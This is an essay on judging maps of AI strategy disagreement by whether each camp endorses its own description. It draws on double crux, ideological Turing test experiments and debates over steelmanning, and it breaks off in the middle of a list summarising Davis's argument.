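# Testing maps of AI strategy disagreement by whether each camp endorses its own description

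## What does it mean for a camp to endorse its entry in a crux map?

A crux map is a published account that explains a disagreement by listing the beliefs on which the opposing sides divide. Such maps are useful in AI strategy, which concerns how governments, companies and researchers should handle AI systems that may come to outperform people at most tasks, because informed people hold incompatible views on it. Some want an international halt to the most advanced work, some want developers to continue while safety research keeps pace, and some think the whole discussion exaggerates how quickly any technology can change the world. A good map lets newcomers see which belief leads to which conclusion, and helps people who disagree look for evidence that would change one of their minds.

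A mapmaker can also give plausible reasons for a camp's position that are not the camp's real reasons, and few readers would notice. Someone who has never met a supporter of a halt cannot tell whether the reasons given are the real ones. Supporters usually can, so they are the obvious people to ask.

### Where the idea of a crux comes from

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops, helped spread the term through an exercise called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another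 by their clothes. One person believes B and the other considers it wishful thinking. Once both accept that schools should have uniforms if B is true and should not if B is false, they can turn to the narrower question of whether B is true, which someone could study. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts agreement on those two if-then statements as success, even if the pair still disagree about uniforms.

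As a safeguard, the exercise has the two people imagine B settled, first one way and then the other, and watch for any hesitation about whether A would really follow. Sabien urges caution because people in an argument tend to bury the belief their position depends on in a long list of supporting points, sometimes without knowing it. For example, someone who defends dress codes because they reduce distraction might see that claim refuted, still want dress codes, and so discover a reason they had never stated.

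Even so, CFAR says each person has "a tremendous comparative advantage" at knowing the structure of their own beliefs. Double crux uses that advantage by having each participant report their own cruxes while their partner asks questions. A mapmaker gives it up, because one writer reports everybody's cruxes, often from published work, and the people described aren't there to object.

A change of mind by the researcher who writes as davidad shows how a crux works in AI strategy. In *Dialogue*, an exchange from 2026, he recalls believing for years that an AI system's strategic ability could grow without its moral ability. He still thinks the two can be separated in principle, but he now believes that the most efficient route to strategic ability in practice is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. This change in belief made alignment (getting an AI system to do what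 its overseers intend) look far easier to him.

Few cruxes are so decisive that the answer would move someone from one camp to another. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules agreed in advance, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues treated a crux as a matter of degree. They looked for questions resolving by about 2030 whose answers would most change a participant's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. In one illustration, a person puts that risk at 25% and gives some nearer event a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%; if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The event matters a great deal to this person's estimate, but neither outcome would lead them to dismiss the risk.

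CFAR mentions a messier case, in which a person has something like eight supporting beliefs and any five would be enough to support the conclusion. Strictly, none of the eight is a crux, because the person could give up any one and still hold the conclusion. A mapmaker who labels one of them the crux misdescribes the person, even though that belief is a real reason for the conclusion.

### Maps, camps and entries

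Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew one of the earlier crux maps in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). Each hypothesis in their diagram is a question, and arrows show which arguments and research approaches each answer supports. One question is whether a catastrophic AI failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. Cottier and Shah write that answering yes seems central to many people's thinking about AI risk, and that they associate this answer most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that helped found the field of alignment.

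That comment is a small example of an entry, the part of a map that sets out what one camp believes and why. A camp is a group of people whom a mapmaker treats as holding one position, though they may not have asked to be grouped. Cottier and Shah warn that their diagram lacks the nuance to capture everyone's views, and a mapmaker who sorts the whole field into two or three camps has more reason to give that warning.

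Three positions come up often in arguments about AI strategy. MIRI holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would most likely cause human extinction if anyone built it soon with anything like current methods. It calls for a globally enforced moratorium.

A second group expects alignment to be workable, in the sense that enough effort could achieve it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had seen simple training interventions make successive models better behaved. He also thinks developers can avoid aligning a superintelligence directly if they have an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. But he says that nobody yet knows how to align models whose actions people can no longer understand. *The state of AI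 safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

The remaining camp doubts the risk or the timeline. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow because users, firms and laws have to adapt. A camp's name alone can misdescribe its members. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the label "AI skeptics", pointing out that they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. One participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues placed in their skeptical group objected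 similarly: "I consider that I'm risk concerned".

### Four things a mapmaker can get wrong

A mapmaker can misstate a camp's conclusion, its reasons, its confidence, or which of its reasons is the crux. These errors often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, misdescribed the philosopher Will MacAskill's views in two ways. Bensinger got a conclusion wrong when he wrote that MacAskill thought government monitoring of computing power was a bad idea. MacAskill replied that he definitely disagreed with that view. Bensinger also overstated MacAskill's confidence by writing that he thought things would be totally fine as long as AI progress stayed on trend. MacAskill does lean optimistic, but he puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1–10%, which is too high for someone who thinks things will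 be totally fine.

Even a camp's supporters can get its reasons wrong. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's work surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, and they suspected that some of the new sympathisers were people whom the model had disappointed. They found this strange because their case for slow change never depended on AI capabilities stalling. They argue that effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. If so, those readers agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion for a reason the two reject.

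The hardest error to see is listing a belief that a camp does hold as a crux when it isn't one for them. In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, was surprised at how little they had said about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which was a crux for him. Narayanan and Kapoor did believe that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, so an entry listing this belief would have been accurate. But they say it is not a crux for them, because even if self-improvement arrived, they would still expect AI to be limited by obstacles outside the technology that a better technical design would not remove.

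### The pause camp

Suppose a mapmaker writes, "The pause camp wants a halt to advanced AI development because it expects superintelligence by 2028." Suppose too that many members of the camp do think superintelligence is likely by then. A careful outsider could check each clause and find nothing false, since the members want the halt and expect superintelligence by that date.

The mistake is in the word "because", and a counterfactual question reveals it: *Suppose you became convinced that superintelligence would not arrive until 2045, and you updated your other beliefs accordingly. Would you still want the pause now?* Most members say yes. They want a pause because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and they doubt that extra years alone would fix that. So the mapmaker is right that they want a pause but has misidentified the crux. They say no to a second question, which tests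 the replacement crux: *Suppose you became convinced that a reliable method of alignment existed and that every developer would use it. Would you still want the pause?*

The instruction to let other beliefs change matters because a few members might reason that seventeen more years would be enough to solve alignment, and so stop supporting a pause. For them the date is a crux because it changes what they believe about alignment. The original entry describes these members correctly, but it is wrong about the majority.

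Numbers can raise the same alarm. If giving up B would mean giving up A, then A can hold only where B holds, and nobody can consistently be more confident of A than of B:

P(A) ≤ P(B)

Suppose a member is 85% confident that a pause is right and gives superintelligence by 2028 a 40% chance. Then "superintelligence will arrive by 2028" cannot be a strict crux for that member. A weaker claim, such as "there is a serious chance of superintelligence by 2028", still could be, because a 40% chance of disaster may be reason enough to stop. The two probabilities don't settle whether it is a crux, so the member has to be asked the counterfactual question.

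It matters in practice which belief the mapmaker names. Readers of the faulty entry would expect the camp to shrink if AI progress slowed. When it did not, they might well conclude that its members had been arguing in bad faith.

MIRI provides a similar real example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of its leading figures, write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that they do not know when superintelligence will arrive. It might be ten years away, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and they want humanity to act under that uncertainty. A hurried mapmaker could still take short timelines for the crux, because MIRI's public statement mentions that estimates of the arrival date have shortened dramatically. An entry that tied their case to 2028 would be wrong. Someone would still have to ask them what they would want if they knew the date was 2045, since they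 do not say, and part of their urgency comes from not knowing how much more warning there will be.

A skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues is the opposite case. The researchers sorted participants into camps by how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. This participant wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. The forecast determined this person's camp, but whether the risk was 1% or 25% was not a crux for what they thought governments should do.

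### What endorsement settles

A camp member endorses an entry if they judge that it correctly states their own view and reasons, whether or not the view is true. A member of the pause camp can endorse an entry that rests on a false claim about alignment, as long as the camp makes that claim. A mapmaker who thinks the camp is badly mistaken can still write an entry that every member would endorse.

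Endorsement also doesn't require the camps to agree. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues could summarise the other group's arguments well, but neither group moved substantially toward the other's estimate of the risk. Endorsement requires even less agreement than double crux, because opponents of a pause can grant that the entry is faithful while rejecting its if-then statement. They might think a pause would be useless even if alignment turns out to be impossible.

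The definition has two complications. People can be wrong about their own cruxes, as the defender of dress codes was, and they have nothing at stake when they answer a hypothetical question. Members of a camp also differ, so "the camp endorses its entry" can only mean that some share of them do.

No camp can vouch alone for a crux map's claim that a given belief divides it from another camp. The alignment researcher John Wentworth encountered this problem with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He looked for the smallest change that would turn his own picture of AI into Yudkowsky's, and guessed that Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in concepts too alien to translate into human ones. Yudkowsky replied that he also doubts whether current machine learning can reliably point an AI system at any goal its builders intend, and guessed that more of the disagreement lay there. Wentworth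 answered that he shares this doubt, so it could hardly be what separates them. Yudkowsky is the authority on his own beliefs, but identifying where he and Wentworth disagree also requires knowing what Wentworth believes.

### Three checks

In an ideological Turing test, someone states an opposing view, and people who hold that view judge whether one of them could have written it. The test could catch a wrong conclusion, a reason they wouldn't give, or a misjudged level of confidence. It is less reliable for catching a wrong crux, because a writer can list all the right reasons without showing which one the view depends on, unless the judges also ask what would change the writer's mind.

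Steelmanning means building the strongest version of an opposing argument, whether or not anyone holds it. It could reveal one kind of error about a camp's reasons, where a mapmaker has given the camp a weaker argument than the best one available. But a mapmaker can steelman a camp without asking any of its members, so steelmanning cannot show that the camp uses the better argument, or that the map describes the camp's conclusion, confidence or crux correctly.

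Author review means showing a description to the people it describes and recording or acting on their corrections. It could catch all four errors, though an error in the crux is the easiest to miss. A member of the pause camp who skims the entry about 2028 will see a policy they support and a date they believe in, and may well approve it unless someone asks about 2045.

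## How does an ideological Turing test work, and do people pass it?

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a 2011 post on the economics website Econlib. It is named after Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge converses with a person and a computer. The computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

Caplan was replying to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist. Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, because they listen, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. His example was opponents of Keynesian economics, which holds that governments should support spending when an economy is weak. He said that when they try to explain a Keynesian argument, they get it badly wrong. Caplan found this self-congratulatory, but he thought that stating an opposing view as well as its supporters do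 was a real sign of objectivity, and that people who boasted of this skill could take a test.

One reader complained that Caplan's post about describing opponents accurately quoted Krugman without his opening words, "In my experience with these things", and so presented his impression as a flat claim about all conservatives.

### Caplan's chat room

Caplan offered to enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

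The five real liberals give the vote a baseline. If the voters learned nothing in the hour and guessed at random, about one in six would pick Caplan. To pass, he would only have to look no more suspicious than the liberals around him.

To make the comparison fair, Caplan wanted to set intellectuals against intellectuals and test each person on views from their own field. But the contest could not have settled Krugman's claim about conservatives, because Caplan had entered a libertarian instead. He expected the libertarian to win because of what universities teach. Nobody could get an economics doctorate from Princeton without learning the basics of Keynesian economics, he wrote, but it was easy to get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He was in effect predicting that a minority will know the majority's view better than the majority knows the minority's, and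 a later experiment tested this.

A week later, in another post for Econlib (2011), Caplan described how he might lose. He didn't follow the news, so a question about a minor scandal or sport could expose him. He also doubted that he could fake a political mood or choose the words that a liberal of 2011 would use. A reader answered that all this was irrelevant to whether Caplan could state what liberals believe. That seems right, but the objection doesn't apply to another of Caplan's worries. He feared that if he were asked for arguments, he would get carried away and forget what liberals take for granted. Knowing what a camp takes for granted is part of knowing its view.

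### Scoring by detection

In Caplan's vote, judges try to detect the impostor. In the simplest written version, they read a mix of genuine statements and imitations and label each one real or fake.

The obvious score is the share of imitations that the judges call real. It can mislead, because trusting judges call nearly everything real. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares two rates. The hit rate is the share of genuine statements that judges call real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of imitations that they call real:

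d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% is at the centre, so z(0.50) is 0, and larger proportions give positive values.

Suppose judges call 60% of genuine statements real, and 55% of imitations. Then d′ is z(0.60) minus z(0.55), or about 0.253 − 0.126, which rounds to 0.13. If the judges read equal numbers of each kind, they are right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A d′ of zero would mean they could not tell the two apart. Judges who were right about 70% of each kind would have a d′ of about 1.05.

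A more trusting group might call 90% of genuine statements and 88% of imitations real. Their d′ is about 0.11, almost the same as before. The imitators fool these judges 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the earlier judges, but most of that difference comes from the judges' willingness to believe people. Reporting only how often the imitators succeed leaves this out.

Even d′ can be low because the imitators know the view well or because the judges are poor at spotting imitations, and the formula can't separate the two.

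### Scoring by agreement

Researchers can also ask members of the camp how strongly they agree with a statement, rather than who they think wrote it. They compare these ratings with the ones members give to statements by real members of their own camp. Clumsy phrasing or ignorance of sport lowers the ratings less here, because raters are responding to the reason the statement gives.

The baseline is necessary because people often disagree with their own side's arguments. An average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale would be a poor result if a camp's members rate one another's statements at 6, but an excellent one if they rate them at 4.5.

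Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because people can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision or reject one that a fellow member sincerely holds. For example, some people refuse a vaccine because they fear needles, but someone who doesn't mind needles and refuses because of side effects would mark that reason "disagree".

### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used agreement scoring on a large scale. They describe their study as the first to turn Caplan's idea into a formal measure, although a 1972 study of hawks and doves had given people a similar task.

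The study's 600 writers came from Prolific, an online panel, with 100 on each side of three disputes in Britain: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, the country's departure from the European Union. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give, then did the same for someone on the other side. A different group of 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each dispute, rated the arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ten raters from each side scored each argument without knowing which side its writer was on.

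Brand and colleagues set two criteria for passing before they collected the data. Under the absolute criterion, an imitation passed with a rater from the imitated side if that rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7). Under the relative criterion, an imitation passed if its rating reached the average that members gave their own side's genuine arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

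| Writers | Position they imitated | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine arguments | Pass rate, absolute | Pass rate, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
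| Leavers | Against Brexit | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | For Brexit | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

In every row, the imitations scored lower than the genuine arguments. The gap was tiny for vegans and largest for vaccine opponents, whose arguments in favour of vaccines scored three quarters of a point lower than the genuine ones. Brand and colleagues read the results as evidence of high mutual understanding, but concede that pass rates like these could be seen as either surprisingly good or surprisingly bad.

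The 54% pass rate is hard to interpret, partly because the article reports no pass rate for genuine arguments. The relative threshold is close to the average genuine rating, so many genuine arguments must miss it too. A score of 54% would be good for an impostor if real vaccine opponents reached the threshold 60% of the time, but mediocre if they reached it 85% of the time.

The pass rates for veganism depend heavily on the criterion. Under the absolute criterion, the rate is 71% for non-vegans imitating vegans and 32% for vegans imitating non-vegans. Under the relative criterion, the two groups tie. Brand and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters. Vegans agree strongly with almost any argument for veganism, while non-vegans mostly answer "neither agree nor disagree", even to arguments for their own side. The relative criterion is fairer here because it is hard to win strong agreement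 from people who don't agree strongly with one another.

It is also fragile. The non-vegans' average of 4.49 rounds down to 4, so a vegan's imitation passed if a non-vegan felt neutral about it. An average of 4.51 would have rounded up to 5, and the vegans' pass rate would have fallen to some lower figure. Rounding affects the comparison between topics as well. The threshold was 5 for both sides of Brexit and 6 for vaccines, which helps to explain why Brexit has the higher relative pass rates. Under the absolute criterion, with a threshold of 6 for everyone, the order reverses and the vaccine imitators do slightly better. (By the rounding rule, vaccine supporters should have had identical rates under both criteria, since 5.57 rounds to 6. The reported 49% and 54% differ slightly all the same.)

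The veganism data also reveal a more serious problem with using agreement to test accuracy. Non-vegans rated arguments *for* veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than arguments against it. A vegan who misread the instructions and argued for veganism would therefore have done about as well with non-vegan raters as a real non-vegan. The ratings show that many non-vegans see merit in the vegan case, but not that those arguments describe why non-vegans eat as they do.

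#### What the editing removed

Brand and colleagues edited the arguments before anyone rated them. They changed third-person statements to first person, so "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles", and deleted the sarcasm and insults that many writers had added. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who expect to become magnetic or to have trackers inside them, but the raters saw a plain first-person statement of those fears.

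The editing suits Brand and colleagues' question, which was whether people know their opponents' reasons. A rater who saw the insult would have known that an outsider had written it, and might have disagreed out of annoyance. But the pass rates therefore reflect the editors' work as well as the writers'. The unedited text would probably have passed less often, though they report no ratings of it, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be modest, because even without the word "idiots", the magnetism argument is a poor account of most vaccine opponents' reasons.

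A crux map doesn't have this help, because its readers see whatever tone the mapmaker chose. A camp may well reject an entry that lists its reasons correctly but in a sneering tone, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

#### Who did well

Brand and colleagues predicted that people who spent more time researching a topic, or discussing it with those who disagreed, would pass more often, but they found no such benefit. On vaccines, people who reported frequent discussions were if anything a little less likely to pass. On veganism, the same was true for both research and discussion under the absolute criterion, perhaps because vegans discuss veganism more than other people do and stricter raters judged them.

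The measure was crude because each person only reported how often they read or argued about the topic. Someone could read about it every week but only from their own side. Still, a mapmaker's long familiarity with a debate is weak evidence that their entries are right.

The results did not support Caplan's prediction about minorities either. Vegans and vaccine opponents are both outnumbered in Britain and must hear the majority's case constantly. But after accounting for differences between individual writers, raters and arguments, Brand and colleagues found no sign under the relative criterion that either side of any dispute was more likely to pass. The study tested members of the public, so it leaves open whether Caplan was right about economists.

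People who passed thought better of their opponents. On Brexit the difference was small, with 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejecting the idea that the other side was ignorant. On veganism, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, but under the relative criterion the figures were 58% and 56%.

### Democrats and Republicans

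Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols scored the test by detection in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History. They collected the data in 2019, before writers could use a chatbot to draft a convincing paragraph.

The 902 writers were American Democrats and Republicans in roughly equal numbers. Each wrote at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". The researchers assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers told the truth and half had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Imitators therefore had to sound like members of the other party as well as give its reasons, and they could lose the bonus if their contempt showed. The researchers threw out a few statements that were unintelligible, copied from the internet or written to the wrong prompt.

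Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, a mixture of real and fake from both parties, and earned more for each correct guess. They did no better than chance, and neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from imitators. Readers who felt sure of a guess were no more likely to be right. Readers also judged the fake Republicans to be just as Republican as the real ones, which suggests that the imitators neither understated nor exaggerated Republican views.

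Strong partisans imitated the other party as well as moderates did. Writers' forecasts of how well their own statements would do were about right on average, but an individual's forecast was unrelated to how well that person did. A mapmaker's confidence in having described a camp accurately may be just as uninformative.

These results may mean that Democrats and Republicans understand each other very well. As Mastroianni and colleagues point out, they hear about each other all the time, and everyone knows which party supports abortion rights. But 100 words may also be too few to reveal a misunderstanding. One commenter on the study gave the extreme example that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and nobody could tell whether it was true.

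The researchers also used statistical models to try to tell the real statements from the imitations. Several did no better than the readers. But one, a form of regression that picks out the most useful features of a text, classified about 70% of the statements correctly, and a later version that added a language model did better still. So the imitations did differ from the real statements in ways the readers missed, though not necessarily because the imitators misunderstood the politics they were imitating. The same commenter had taken the test and identified a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote. A model could learn to use features like these, which have little to do with whether the writer has the party's reasons right.

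Readers in this experiment were no better at judging their own party's statements than the other party's. This is the most awkward finding for crux maps, because the reason to ask a camp about its own entry is that members can recognise a false account where outsiders can't. But the readers had to guess whether a stranger was sincere, which is harder than saying whether a description fits oneself. The result therefore counts against relying on members to guess who wrote what, but it doesn't refute the case for asking them about their own entry.

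### Why ObamaCare came out differently

Mike Yeomans reached a gloomier conclusion in *The straw man effect* (2022), finding that people overall had limited ability to reproduce the other side's case. He paid partisans on both sides of the American health-care debate to play an imitation game in which they described the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. He used language-processing algorithms to compare the imitations with genuine arguments and find each side's blind spots.

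These imitations were generally *less* extreme than the genuine arguments, whereas the title suggests the opposite, since a straw man is usually a cruder or wilder version of the real view. A crux map could contain the same error if a mapmaker who wants to be fair to a camp makes its demands sound more moderate than they are. Readers from outside the camp would take the result for a generous description.

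Yeomans found that politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side, but not the other side. In the British study, research and discussion didn't help either. These results make it hard to assume that experts on a dispute understand both camps accurately.

Mastroianni and colleagues noticed that his results conflicted with theirs and with those of Brand and colleagues. They wondered whether the difference came from the issues or from the format, since some participants listed arguments while others wrote whole statements. The format can't be the full explanation, because participants supplied arguments in both the British study and the ObamaCare study, and those two studies got opposite results.

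Brand and colleagues asked for three reasons that someone might give, and an imitation passed if the raters agreed with it. Yeomans asked for the *most common* arguments, so his participants also had to know which ones opponents use most. Someone could write an acceptable argument against ObamaCare and still be wrong about what its opponents usually say. A mapmaker has to do Yeomans's harder task, since an entry is supposed to give the reasons that matter to the camp.

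The topics may matter too. Most Americans can say what the two parties stand for, while the arguments about a health-insurance law are more technical and fewer people hear both sides. This is a guess, because no one has tested all the topics with the same procedure.

Much of the conflict, though, comes from how the studies were scored. Yeomans broadly agrees with Mastroianni and colleagues that people have limited ability to tell genuine arguments from imitations, and in both studies software found differences that people missed. Mastroianni and colleagues let human readers decide who passed, so everyone did. If they had failed every imitation that a model could identify, they would have reported many failures, and their paper would have read more like Yeomans's.

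So people can often write something their opponents will accept, at least on familiar topics. It is more doubtful whether they can reproduce the pattern of reasons their opponents really give.

### Arguing the other side as an exercise

Some researchers use the test to change how opponents feel about each other. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants from an American university argue either their own side or the opposite one on issues such as abortion. Some debated a partner by text chat, and others wrote without a partner. Judges then decided who had argued best and who was pretending.

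Participants who argued the opposite side felt less animosity afterwards towards people they disagreed with. About two weeks later, the drop was still detectable among those who had debated, but not among those who had only written, of whom just 13 remained in the study.

The participants whom the judges found authentic did not change more than the others, which suggests that making the effort may soften people whether or not they get the view right. A mapmaker who did the exercise might become kinder to a camp and still misstate its reasons.

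### What a pass would tell a mapmaker

None of these experiments dealt with AI strategy. The closest evidence on that subject comes from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which skeptics and worried forecasters summarized each other's arguments. The camps in AI strategy are smaller and less familiar than America's political parties, so outsiders may know their views less well.

If an entry passes, its mapmaker learns that the camp's members find it plausible, meaning either that they see nothing in it an ally would be unlikely to write or that they broadly agree with its reasons. This rules out gross caricature, but it doesn't show that the entry states their crux.

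An outsider who believed the faulty entry, which made superintelligence by 2028 the pause camp's crux, could pass the test by either scoring method. They could write 100 words in a member's voice, including a sincere-sounding passage on how little time is left. Many members share that forecast, so they would find nothing odd in the statement and rate it highly. The entry would still be wrong, because most of the camp would want the pause even if the date were 2045.

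Judges in Caplan's chat room could catch this mistake by asking the counterfactual question about 2045. An impostor who had mistaken the date for the crux would drop the demand for a pause, and most members would notice. Brand and colleagues and Mastroianni and colleagues used written statements, so their judges could not ask questions. Mastroianni and colleagues suspect that live questioning might not help much, since judges may not know what to ask and honest people can start to look suspicious too. With a crux map, judges would at least know which belief to ask about first.

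A failure is also ambiguous. The writer may have misunderstood the camp, understood it but used the wrong slang, or given a reason that some members hold and the rest reject. In the last case, a genuine member who gave the same reason would also have failed. The mapmaker can check for this by running genuine members' statements through the same test.

Passing also means little if the judges perform at chance, because a bad entry then passes as easily as a good one. The mapmaker could check for this by including a few entries with deliberate errors, such as a reason the camp is known to reject. If members approve those entries, their approval of the real one is very weak evidence that it is accurate.

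Small camps make the problem worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% hit rate and a 55% false-alarm rate, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,500 judgements of genuine statements and as many of imitations. Mastroianni and colleagues had roughly twice that many from readers judging their own party, so their finding of chance performance is solid. Twenty members of an AI camp who each read four genuine statements and four imitations would supply 80 judgements of each kind, enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more. An imitation with a subtler error would probably go undetected.

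## Does a steelman show what the other side believes?

A mapmaker who can't recruit hundreds of judges may prefer to build a steelman, the strongest version of an opposing argument, because anyone can do it alone. Suppose a writer who opposes a pause in AI development finds the pause camp's published arguments weak. The writer fills the gaps, drops the weakest premise and puts the result in a crux map. Readers will probably think this generous, but they won't know whether anyone in the camp believes it.

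### Restating a view until its owner agrees

An older rule lets the person described judge the description. In 1952 the psychotherapist Carl Rogers suggested that people in a heated argument stop and agree that nobody may speak until they have restated the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "to that speaker's satisfaction". He warned that this is much harder than it sounds. The proposal comes from his half of an article republished as Rogers and Roethlisberger (1991), *Barriers and Gateways to Communication*.

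Rogers also imagined using the method between countries. A neutral group would summarise each country's view of a dispute, revise the summary until that country agreed with it, and then distribute both summaries widely. The same procedure applied to camps would be very nearly a crux map with author review. Rogers admitted that nobody knew whether it would work on such a scale, because therapists had only watched small groups meeting face to face.

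Carl Rogers thought that if labour and management could each state the other's case in a way the other accepted, they would almost surely reach a reasonable solution. In a commentary printed with the 1991 version of his article, John Gabarro of Harvard Business School replied that understanding cannot resolve a conflict by itself. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues supports Gabarro's view, since the AI forecasters in it summarised each other's arguments well and still disagreed.

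The game theorist Anatol Rapoport adopted Rogers's rule in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates* and added two more. After restating the opponent's position, a debater should work out when that position would be right, and then look for ways the two debaters are alike. Rapoport thought almost any opinion is right under some conditions, as "black is white" is when it describes a photographic negative.

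Rapoport had the opponent judge whether the restatement was faithful, while the critic looked for merit in the position. Someone who builds a steelman does both jobs at once, so the argument mixes the opponent's beliefs with the critic's repairs, and readers can't tell which is which.

Most people know these rules from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote his own version from memory in 2013. As RationalWiki's article *Rapoport's Rules* quotes it, a critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should next list any points of agreement, mention anything learned from the target, and only then criticise.

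People sometimes refer to Rapoport's rule as steelmanning. But as Younis (2026) points out in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Dennett wants a clear and fair restatement, which doesn't have to be stronger than the original. A restatement satisfies Rapoport's rule when the opponent endorses it, whereas a steelman only has to be stronger than the original, which the critic can judge without asking anyone.

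Dennett's condition, that the target should wish they had thought of putting it that way, slightly blurs the difference between describing a view and improving it. The target may be admiring an improvement, and people do sometimes adopt a flattering distortion of their own view. A description can also meet the condition while getting the crux wrong, just as it can pass the ideological Turing test.

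Dennett tried the rules on Robert Kane, a philosopher whose theory of free will he profoundly disagreed with, and sent him the draft chapter. Kane replied that, despite their differences, the treatment was "extensive and generally fair". Others whom Dennett criticized this way were less cordial, and he suspected that criticism can be harder to bear when it is fair. An angry reply is therefore weak evidence that a restatement was wrong.

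People who believe in Rapoport's rule may still fail to follow it, and Rapoport himself was accused of this. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a reply by someone whose work he had just commented on, accepts his principles for disputes between individuals but finds a "wide discrepancy" between them and his practice.

### The dispute over steelmanning

Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the case against routine steelmanning in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

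1. What a person believes is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the belief is any good.
2. A steelman replaces the person's claim with one that the critic finds more plausible.
3. A critic who answers the steelman has therefore changed the subject, and a critic who mistakes it for the person's view is wrong about that person.
4. Most arguments go better if each side understands what the other believes and what would change their mind.
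5. So people should normally try to pass the ideological Turing test (ITT) and look for cruxes, and should save steelmanning for special purposes such as brainstorming.

Bensinger wants people to pass the test on substance. He doesn't care whether they can imitate an opponent's jargon or speech patterns, which removes Caplan's worry about sounding like a liberal of 2011. (Nor does Bensinger always meet his own standard, as his mistakes about MacAskill's views show.)

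Two people who often appear in maps of AI strategy have complained about steelmen of their own views. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that these versions "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky went further and wrote that steelmanning usually produces something weaker than the original. Both men have an interest in thinking their own arguments are better than other people's versions, so Yudkowsky's claim about strength is hard to assess. But Karnofsky is the best available judge of whether a steelman resembles his own views.

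Yudkowsky does allow a critic to reject someone's reason for X, accept X for a different reason, and ask to move on. But the critic must be ready for the other person to say no because the original reason matters for what comes later. In AI strategy, for example, two people might both want a pause, one because nobody can align a superintelligence and the other because workers need time to adapt. They would end the pause under different conditions, and a mapmaker who swapped one reason for the other would get those conditions wrong.

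Zack M. Davis reversed Bensinger's conclusion, and his title, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024):

1. People who care about the truth usually argue in order to learn about the world, and other people's beliefs about it interest them less.
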